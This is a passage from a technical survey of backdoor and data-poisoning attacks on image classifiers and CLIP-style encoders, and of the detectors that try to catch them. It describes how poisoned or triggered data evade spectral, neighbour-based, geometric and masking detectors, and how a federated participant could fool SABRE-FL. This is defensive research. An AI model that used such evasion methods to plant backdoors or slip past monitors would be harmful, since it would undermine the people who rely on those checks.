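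Other clean-label attacks put no trigger in the training images. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) slightly change images from the target class until their features resemble those of images from another class with the trigger added. The changed images still look normal and have correct labels. A network that learns to assign their features to the target class also tends to assign images with the trigger to that class, although it never saw the trigger in training.

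The attack was tested on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisoned and 800 clean images in the target class. The victim retrained only the last layer of an already trained network to tell the two classes apart. Accuracy was 98.2% on clean images but 43.7% on images from the other class that carried the trigger.

Spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, even though Saha and colleagues specified which class to search. In each pair, the detector removed 135 of the 900 images in the target class. In the other two pairs, 8 and 55 of the removed images were poisoned.

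The lack of separation that Saha and colleagues cite can't fully explain this. If clean and poisoned images had scored the same, 135 removals would have caught about 15 poisoned images per pair, and the chance of catching none in even one pair would have been less than one in ten million. The poisoned images must have had unusually low scores, which means they lay close to the class average along the direction of greatest variance. The same thing happened with the poisoned cats in the first section.

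Spectral signatures rely on training to amplify the trigger in the features, but these poisoned images contain no trigger, and the victim keeps all the layers that compute the features fixed. When Saha and colleagues built the poison for an earlier layer and retrained the three layers after it, the attack became weaker, with accuracy on images with the trigger at 64.6%, compared with 50.4% when only the last layer was retrained. They did not test whether retraining more layers also made the poison easier to detect.

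### Checking the labels of neighbours

If a poisoned image has the features of another class, its nearest neighbours may reveal that it is poisoned. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) find the $k$ training images with the closest features to each image. They remove the image if its label is not the most common one among these neighbours.

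In one experiment, five poisoned pictures of ships have features that surround those of a particular picture of a frog, so that the network will classify the frog as a ship. If the five ships lie close together among ordinary frogs, then with $k=7$ each has four poisoned ships and three frogs as neighbours, and the filter keeps it because most of its neighbours share its label. With $k=11$, each has four poisoned ships and seven frogs as neighbours, and the filter removes it. In general, $k$ should be more than twice the number of poisoned images.

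Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against two attacks, feature collision (the dog and fish attack) and convex polytope (the attack that surrounds the victim image).

| Filter | Feature collision: poison removed | Feature collision: clean images removed | Convex polytope: poison removed | Convex polytope: clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of nearest neighbours | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
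| Distance from the class mean | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class support vector machine | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |

Neither the feature collision attack nor the polytope attack worked after the victim trained on the filtered data. The totals combine many separate attacks, each with only 50 poisoned images for feature collision or five for the polytope. The defender doesn't know how many images are poisoned, but can choose a large $k$ to be safe. Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to one to two times the class size. Much larger values remove too many clean images, and accuracy falls sharply once $k$ exceeds four times the class size.

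The filter can handle only a limited amount of poison. With 50 clean images per class and $k=50$, about 25 poisoned images that lie close together would be enough to win the vote. The filter also gets worse if the victim image's true class is smaller than the others, because the image then has fewer correctly labelled neighbours. In the experiments, duplicating the smaller class's images until all classes were the same size fixed this.

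The filter also needs a network that has not been trained on the poisoned images. In the feature-collision test, Peri and colleagues first trained the network on clean data, and in the polytope test they trained it on 48,000 clean images before filtering a separate set of 500. A network trained on images with an ordinary backdoor would probably place the poisoned images near each other or near the target class. Their neighbours would then have the same label as them, and the filter would keep them.

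A defender with a clean network might be able to use this filter against hidden triggers, because the poisoned images have features that resemble those of another class. Peri and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that the filter may be less effective against attacks that don't produce the same clustering.

### Can a detector tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

These failures are examples of a general problem that Khaddaj and colleagues illustrated with cats in hats. Without further assumptions, no detector can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. Standard methods for finding bad data assume that most of the data come from a distribution with a known structure, such as a Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so a defender can't identify poison just by showing that some images are unusual.

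This argument rules out a detector that works without assumptions, but typical triggers may not be hard to find, since a defender may reasonably assume that photographs of many different objects don't all contain the same coloured square. A defender may also not care whether an attacker created the feature, because a naturally occurring one can be a weakness too. For example, adding antlers to other CIFAR-10 pictures makes networks more likely to classify them as deer.

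Khaddaj and colleagues describe how the assumption behind each family of defences can fail. Detectors that look for small or simple triggers can miss a trigger such as a hat. Another method assumes that poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones, but clean-label poisons may help. Some defences come with a proof that changing a limited number of training images can't affect the result, but the proof requires every important feature to appear in many images, and real data sets contain useful features that are rare.

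### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on images with feature $\phi$ after training on random subsets that contain exactly $k$ other images with that feature. The output measures how strongly the network favours an image's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more such image:

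$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

A feature is strong if adding one more training image that contains it helps the network recognise it. One more picture of a rare dog breed can help the network recognise that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little. A backdoor trigger should be a strong feature, because it doesn't work without poisoned images and works well with them. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger itself.

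The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method estimates how much each training image $j$ affects the output for each image $z$. It trains many networks on random subsets and fits a linear model with weights $w_{zj}$ to the results. The strength of the feature shared by a group $G$ of $p$ images, out of $n$ in total, is then approximately

$$\frac1p\sum_{z\in G}\left(\frac1p\sum_{j\in G}w_{zj}-\frac1{n-p}\sum_{j\notin G}w_{zj}\right)$$

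A group's value is the average effect its images have on each other minus the average effect other images have on them. The method looks for the group with the highest value. If the trigger is stronger than every other feature of the same size by a large enough margin, that group provably consists of exactly the images with the trigger. Finding it is computationally hard, so in practice the method swaps images in and out of many random groups and scores each image by how often it ends up in a high-value group.

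The following table shows accuracy on images with the trigger (higher is better) in four of the eight CIFAR-10 experiments. "Self-paced learning" is the method that assumes poisoned images don't help with clean ones.

| Attack, share of training set poisoned | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
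| Changed labels, 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | not reported | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Clean label, 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean label, simpler version, 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The strongest-feature method worked in all eight experiments. Self-paced learning did slightly better in most of them, but worse on the two simpler clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger without making the pictures harder to recognise. SPECTRE did surprisingly badly on attacks with changed labels, given how well it did in the tests by Qi and colleagues. The differences in networks and triggers could explain this, as could a poor choice of settings.

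The method requires a lot of computation and discards many clean images. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each experiment. They removed the 10% of training images with the highest scores, or 20% in one case, so when 1.5% of the data were poisoned, at least 85% of the removed images were clean. Accuracy on clean test images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Even a clean data set has a strongest feature, and the method would remove images that contain it, possibly including rare but useful ones.

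The assumption itself failed in the second experiment in the table. Half of the training set still contained so many poisoned images that adding another had no effect, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Even with the true labels, the estimated strengths separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised this to 0.99. A successful backdoor guarantees that the strength is high at some number of poisoned images in the training data, but a defender has to measure it near that number.

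Qi and colleagues' attacks could cause a different problem. Their training images carry weakened triggers, and some keep their correct labels. Adding one such image may therefore have little effect on the others, even though the full trigger works well at test time. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test their method on these attacks.

### Other signs of a backdoor

Several detectors use the network's behaviour instead of the position of its features. Some flag images that the network learns unusually quickly. Others flag images whose classification depends on one small area, or stays the same when the defender changes the image or the network's weights. Hou and colleagues argue that all of these detectors rely on a backdoor being easier to learn than ordinary features. One detector that amplifies the network's weights caught almost 100% of the poisoned images in each of the eight attacks with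 a single target class, but at most 35% in the other 14 attacks. In those 14, the network learned the backdoor slowly, and its classifications depended on larger parts of the image.

Behavioural methods gave mixed results on Qi and colleagues' two attacks. Neural Cleanse, which can also train the network to ignore the trigger it reconstructs, reduced the patches' success rate to 2.2%, but the blended trigger still worked 72.4% of the time. Retraining the network to imitate a version fine-tuned on clean images reduced the success rate to 19.5% for the patches and 9.5% for the blended trigger, but accuracy on clean images fell from about 92% to 81%.

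Qi and colleagues also tested a filter that overlays other pictures on each test image and flags the image if the network's answer is unusually stable. With a threshold that flagged 10% of clean images, the filter caught 99.9% of images with the patches but only 7.4% of those with the blended trigger. When the attacker used fainter patches at test time, the filter caught only 35% of the images, though the attack's success rate fell from 97.5% to 59.7%.

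## Does the separation hold in large pretrained encoders?

Most of the results so far come from small convolutional networks that the defender trained on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. Many current systems instead use features from a large encoder that someone else trained on images from the web. The few tests on vision transformers in earlier sections gave mixed results. In one, the Mahalanobis detector did no better than flagging every image.

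### What is different about CLIP

The best-known encoder of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a vector, called its embedding, and another does the same for a text. The image network can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer. For $N$ pictures with embeddings $z_j$ and captions with embeddings $t_j$, all scaled to length one, training minimises

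$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j}\left[\log\frac{e^{z_j\cdot t_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_j\cdot t_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{z_j\cdot t_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k\cdot t_j/\tau}}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that the network also learns. This pulls each picture towards its own caption and pushes it away from the others. To classify a picture, a user writes texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the one whose embedding is closest.

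CLIP embeddings all have length one, so they lie on a sphere and differ only in direction. The squared distance between two embeddings is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so distance and angle give the same nearest neighbours. CLIP also has no fixed classes. Its training does not pull two dog pictures with different captions to the same point, and a detector that needs class means has to get them from another source.

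The training data are also easier to poison. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that an attack on CLIP can succeed with 0.01% of the training pairs, while attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need 1–10%. Web data sets are often lists of links, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the pictures. A user who downloads a finished encoder usually can't inspect its training data, and the attacker may have trained the encoder.

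### GeoDetect

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies four familiar scores to these embeddings: the average distance to the 10 nearest neighbours, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), kernel density and Mahalanobis distance. The neighbours come from a random batch of 64 or 128 clean images. The defender needs clean data to estimate the mean and covariance, and attacked examples to set the thresholds and train the logistic regression that combines LID over several layers. GAD-VLP, a 2025 detector by the same researchers, used the same four measures, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) describe in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. GeoDetect adds a theory of why these measures should work.

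The theory starts from the observation that embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measure this by the effective rank, $e^{H}/\log D$, where $D$ is the number of features and $H$ is the entropy of the normalised singular values. They find lower values for image-text encoders than for an ordinary ResNet-50. But if embeddings vary equally in all directions, this formula gives $D/\log D$, which is 269 for the usual 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 and 82 for the 512 of a common CLIP model. A lower value could therefore just reflect a smaller embedding. Uneven variance also occurs in ordinary networks, where the detectors that look at low-variance directions rely on it.

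The next step is a formula for the embedding that an attacker would choose:

$$z'=\lambda(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}z,\qquad \lambda>0$$

In a direction where clean embeddings have variance $\sigma^2$, this multiplies the position by $\lambda/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, which is less than 1, so the attack moves every image towards the origin. If the clean mean is at the origin, the attacked image becomes more typical. For example, with variances of 4 and 0.25 and $\lambda=1$, an embedding at (2, 0.5) moves to (0.4, 0.4), and its squared Mahalanobis distance falls from 2 to 0.68. The mean of real CLIP embeddings is not at the origin, so the attack could move an image away from them, but the stated assumptions allow any mean, including the origin.

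The main theorem is false in general. It assumes that clean embeddings lie near a surface, and states that if an attack moves an image's embedding more than three times as far from this surface as clean ones can be, its average distance to clean embeddings increases. Suppose the clean embeddings lie almost exactly on a line, with a standard deviation of 1. A clean image 3 units from the middle is on average 3 units from the others. If an attack moves it next to the middle but 1 unit off the line, that average falls to 1.35 units.

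The measurements are more convincing than the theorem. In a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, attacked embeddings had more of their length in directions where clean embeddings have very little. Li and Li found much the same in an older network. On ImageNet images, neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 0.997 on the CLIP model, and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.966.

These tests favoured the detector, however. The attack changed each pixel by up to 8/255 in order to disturb the embedding, which is what the detector measures. An attack with another aim was harder to detect. ALBEF, another image-text model, passes the image and text embeddings through a further network that combines them, and an attacker can target this joint embedding instead. The AUROCs for ALBEF on ImageNet were:

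| Score | Attack on the image embedding | Attack on the joint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 0.986 | 0.519 |
| Kernel density | 0.968 | 0.668 |
| LID | 0.919 | 0.788 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.999 | 0.814 |

The attack on the joint embedding can leave the image embedding near the clean ones, where its distance to its neighbours is not unusual. LID lost much of its accuracy even though it also used the joint embedding.

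### An attacker who knows the score

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also let the attacker include the detector's score in the search, with a fixed weight of 0.1. In this test, the detector and the attacker used different batches of clean images. The table shows AUROCs for attacks on the image embedding, measured on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. TCL is the same type of model as ALBEF.

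| Model | Neighbour distance: unaware | Neighbour distance: aware | LID: unaware | LID: aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.985 | 0.838 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 1.000 | 0.612 | 0.994 | 0.316 |
| ALBEF | 0.998 | 0.514 | 0.950 | 0.718 |
| TCL | 0.961 | 0.513 | 0.909 | 0.772 |

Neighbour distance was close to chance on two models in this test, so Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' description of GeoDetect as robust is hard to accept for that measure. LID did better, especially on COCO, another captioned collection, where its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. But on CLIP's vision transformer with Flickr30k, LID ranked attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

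Even these figures may overstate how well the detector works. When the attacker targeted ALBEF's joint embedding on Flickr30k, including the LID score in the attacker's search raised the detector's AUROC from 0.743 to 0.898. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the search must have been far from optimal. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that GeoDetect also withstood the more careful attack of Bryniarski and colleagues, but they also call the results above "robust".

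### Response profiles

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, from October 2026, compares an image with 70 general texts instead of with other images. The texts fall into seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. If the rows of $T$ are the text embeddings, the image's responses are

$$s=Tz$$

The detector turns these responses into 43 numbers. For each group it computes four statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, which gives 28. The others include:

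- how evenly the responses spread over the groups;
- how much the responses differ between texts with similar meanings;
- how far the responses in the two strongest groups are from those of clean images, in Mahalanobis distance;
- how much the embedding and the responses change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast.

A small neural network is trained on labelled clean and attacked images to tell them apart using these 43 numbers. One of the numbers is the length of the embedding, which is always 1 by the paper's definition, so either that number is useless or the detector measures the length before scaling.

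The responses contain no information that the embedding lacks, because they are a linear function of it. If the embedding has 512 features, there are at least 442 directions in which a small shift changes none of the 70 responses. Discarding these directions can still help by removing noise. The slightly altered copies add information, and they helped most. On CIFAR-10 with PGD, the group statistics and two closely related numbers had an AUROC of 0.947. Adding the two numbers from the altered copies raised it to 0.978, and using all 43 numbers raised it to 0.987.

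Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three CLIP-style encoders, two of them vision transformers, on three sets of small photographs. When training and testing used the same attack, the AUROC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995 across five attacks. Detectors trained only on PGD had AUROCs between 0.901 and 0.998 on the other four attacks, one of which warps the image instead of changing its pixel values directly. However, using CLIP's confidence in its answer worked better in 6 of the 15 tests on Tiny ImageNet. Confidence was much less useful on STL-10, where its AUROC was as low as 0.58.

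They also compared their detector with the scores that GeoDetect uses, with a separate attack on each detector that took its score into account. These are the average AUROCs over three kinds of attack:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Response profile | 0.793 | 0.838 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.693 | 0.732 |
| Kernel density | 0.689 | 0.752 |
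| LID | 0.656 | 0.648 |

The response profile did best, but its AUROC of 0.793 is weak. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, the detector would catch about 31% of attacked images at a 5% false positive rate. Its lead may partly reflect the score being hard to optimise, since it combines many statistics with three altered copies of the image. The copies also make it slower, at 29 milliseconds per image compared with 6 for neighbour distance.

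*TTP*, a 2026 paper on a defence for CLIP-like models, also concludes that existing test-time defences do not reliably distinguish clean from attacked images.

### Poisoned pairs as local outliers

Methods that look for poison in a class's covariance have two problems with web data: there are no classes to search, and the poison is very rare. If 0.01% of the images are poisoned, they add only $0.0001\|\delta\|^2$ to the variance along the line between the clean and poisoned means, by the mixture formula. The means would have to be 100 standard deviations apart to double that variance.

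The detector of Huang, Erfani and colleagues looks at each image's surroundings instead. The defender trains CLIP on the suspect data and needs no trusted images, and doesn't have to know the trigger, the target or the amount of poison. For an image $q$, let $d_k(q)$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor is

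$$\mathrm{SLOF}(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

If an image is 0.8 from its $k$-th neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.4 from its own $k$-th neighbour, the score is 2. An image about as isolated as its neighbours scores about 1, in both dense and sparse regions. The score therefore suits web data, where some subjects are far more common than others.

Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's estimated LID. In five dimensions, doubling a ball's radius makes its volume 32 times as large. A ratio of 2 is therefore stronger evidence of an outlier than it would be on a line, and the score becomes $2^5=32$.

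Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images have much sparser neighborhoods in feature space than clean ones. In their tests, even general-purpose outlier detectors could outperform methods designed for backdoors, and SLOF and DAO did better still. Cleaning CC3M, a data set of about three million captioned pictures, took less than 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs.

The poison's rarity makes the covariance methods fail, but it probably helps here. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, CC3M would contain about 300 poisoned images. If they lay close together and the defender compared each image with the whole data set, they would be one another's neighbours and could look like an ordinary dense group. A random sample of 2,000 images would contain only 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image would usually be the only one in its sample. An attacker could remove this advantage by using far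 more poison, but the covariance methods might then start to work.

Huang and colleagues also found a backdoor in the original CC3M data that nobody seems to have planted, and a popular public CLIP model had learned it. Like the natural triggers that Khaddaj and colleagues describe, it may be worth removing even if it isn't an attack.

### Masking the image bit by bit

A user who has only a finished encoder and one suspicious image can't look for outliers among the training data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, instead create a set of embeddings from the single image:

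1. Divide the image into 256 patches and cover them one after another in random order, until three quarters of the image is covered.
2. Compute the embedding at each stage.
3. Take the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings and multiply it by a constant to get a radius.
4. Cluster all the embeddings with DBSCAN, which joins points that lie within this radius of each other in sufficiently dense groups.
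5. Flag the image if there is more than one cluster.

The idea is that a trigger dominates the embedding, so covering a few other patches barely changes it and the radius is small. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the embedding jumps to the region that matches the rest of the picture. A clean image's embedding should change gradually as more patches are covered.

The method needs no clean images, but the constant in step 3 does need tuning. It is 5 for the smaller ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. In the tests, 5% of the images carried a trigger, and the attackers had trained the encoders.

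| Attack | Encoder | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5's image encoder | 97.0% | 23.8% |

The detection rates were higher than those of two rival methods in every test, but the false positive rates are too high for many uses. In the test on CLIP's vision transformer, only about 16% of the flagged images had a trigger. If every flagged clean image counts as an error, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 46.9%. DBSCAN may contribute to the false positives, because common versions give isolated points a label of their own. Counting that label as a cluster would flag a clean image with a single stray embedding. Using 64 larger patches reduced the false positive rate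 in this test to 6.7% and still caught 86.4% of triggered images, which seems a better setting for most purposes. Below a JPEG quality of 40, the method could no longer recognise the BadCLIP images on this encoder.

Drupe, the attack with the lowest detection rate, trains the encoder to make triggered and clean embeddings similar. About half of the triggered images that BackdoorIDS missed did not activate the backdoor anyway. Huang and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to evade their detector. Such an attacker controls the training, so they could try to make the embedding change gradually as more of the trigger disappears, which might remove the jump.

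### Filtering participants by their embeddings

*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) studies backdoors in federated learning with CLIP. CLIP stays fixed, and each participant trains only a few vectors that replace the words "a photo of a" in the prompt. Participants send these vectors to a server, which averages them. In the experiments, a quarter of the participants added faint noise to some of their pictures and labeled those pictures as a target class.

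Because the image encoder never trains on this poison, it can't learn to amplify the trigger. The attackers therefore optimise the trigger noise to shift the embedding by itself, as in an adversarial example. Khan and colleagues use this shift to detect the trigger. They add triggers to pictures from Caltech-101, a public collection of object photographs, and train a small network to tell clean embeddings from triggered ones. Participants send the embeddings of their pictures to the server, which leaves out the participants with the highest average scores. To decide how many to leave out, the server has to assume how many are malicious.

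The small network was more than 90% accurate on five other data sets. With plain averaging and no defence, the trigger worked on 93.9% of aircraft pictures and 41.7% of flower pictures. SABRE-FL lowered these figures to 7.6% and 1.1%, and accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. The best of four other defences lowered them to 16.4% and 3.8%.

Khan and colleagues justify this by assuming that each triggered embedding is at least a minimum distance from the clean original. As with FeatureLens, a minimum shift for each image doesn't guarantee that one boundary works for all of them. The results also became unreliable when participants had very different kinds of images. On aircraft images, at the most uneven setting, the trigger worked 81.3% of the time without the defence and 89.6% with it. The server may have been removing honest participants with unusual data.

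Khan and colleagues did not test the filter against an attacker who tries to evade it, and evading it seems easy. The method does not check that the embeddings a participant sends come from the pictures used for training, so a malicious participant could train on triggered pictures and send the embeddings of clean ones.

### What a two-dimensional plot can show

Both papers support their explanations with t-SNE plots, which arrange high-dimensional points in a plane. Khan and colleagues see a clear divide between clean and triggered Caltech-101 embeddings and take it as confirmation of their idea. Their detector's accuracy on other data sets is better evidence, but it shows only that the embeddings can be separated using labels. Only the plots support the stronger claim that the embeddings form distinct clusters. The BackdoorIDS plots show the embeddings of a masked triggered image in two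 groups. The detection rates support the method but don't confirm that the embeddings form two groups.

To make such a plot, t-SNE first gives each pair of points $x_i$ and $x_j$ a weight that measures how close they are:

$$p_{j|i}\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

t-SNE chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then places the points in the plane so that the weights between them, now proportional to $1/(1+\text{distance}^2)$, match the original weights as closely as possible.

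The separate $\sigma_i$ even out differences in density, so a tight group and a loose one can end up the same size in the plot. This is a serious limitation for BackdoorIDS, which depends on the early embeddings being tighter than the later ones. The plotting method also penalises separating close neighbours much more than misplacing distant points, so the width of a gap in the plot is a poor guide to the real distance. It can break a continuous chain of points into pieces, and the embeddings of a gradually masked image form such a chain. Different settings or random starts can also give different plots of the same data.

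A plot can also hide a real separation. In the earlier example with 512 features, an attack that shifts one feature by 5 standard deviations is easy to detect along that feature. But the squared distance averages 1,024 between two clean images, with a standard deviation of 64, and 1,049 between a clean and an attacked image. The two kinds of image are therefore well mixed among each other's neighbours. t-SNE uses only these distances, so it would probably show a single cluster.
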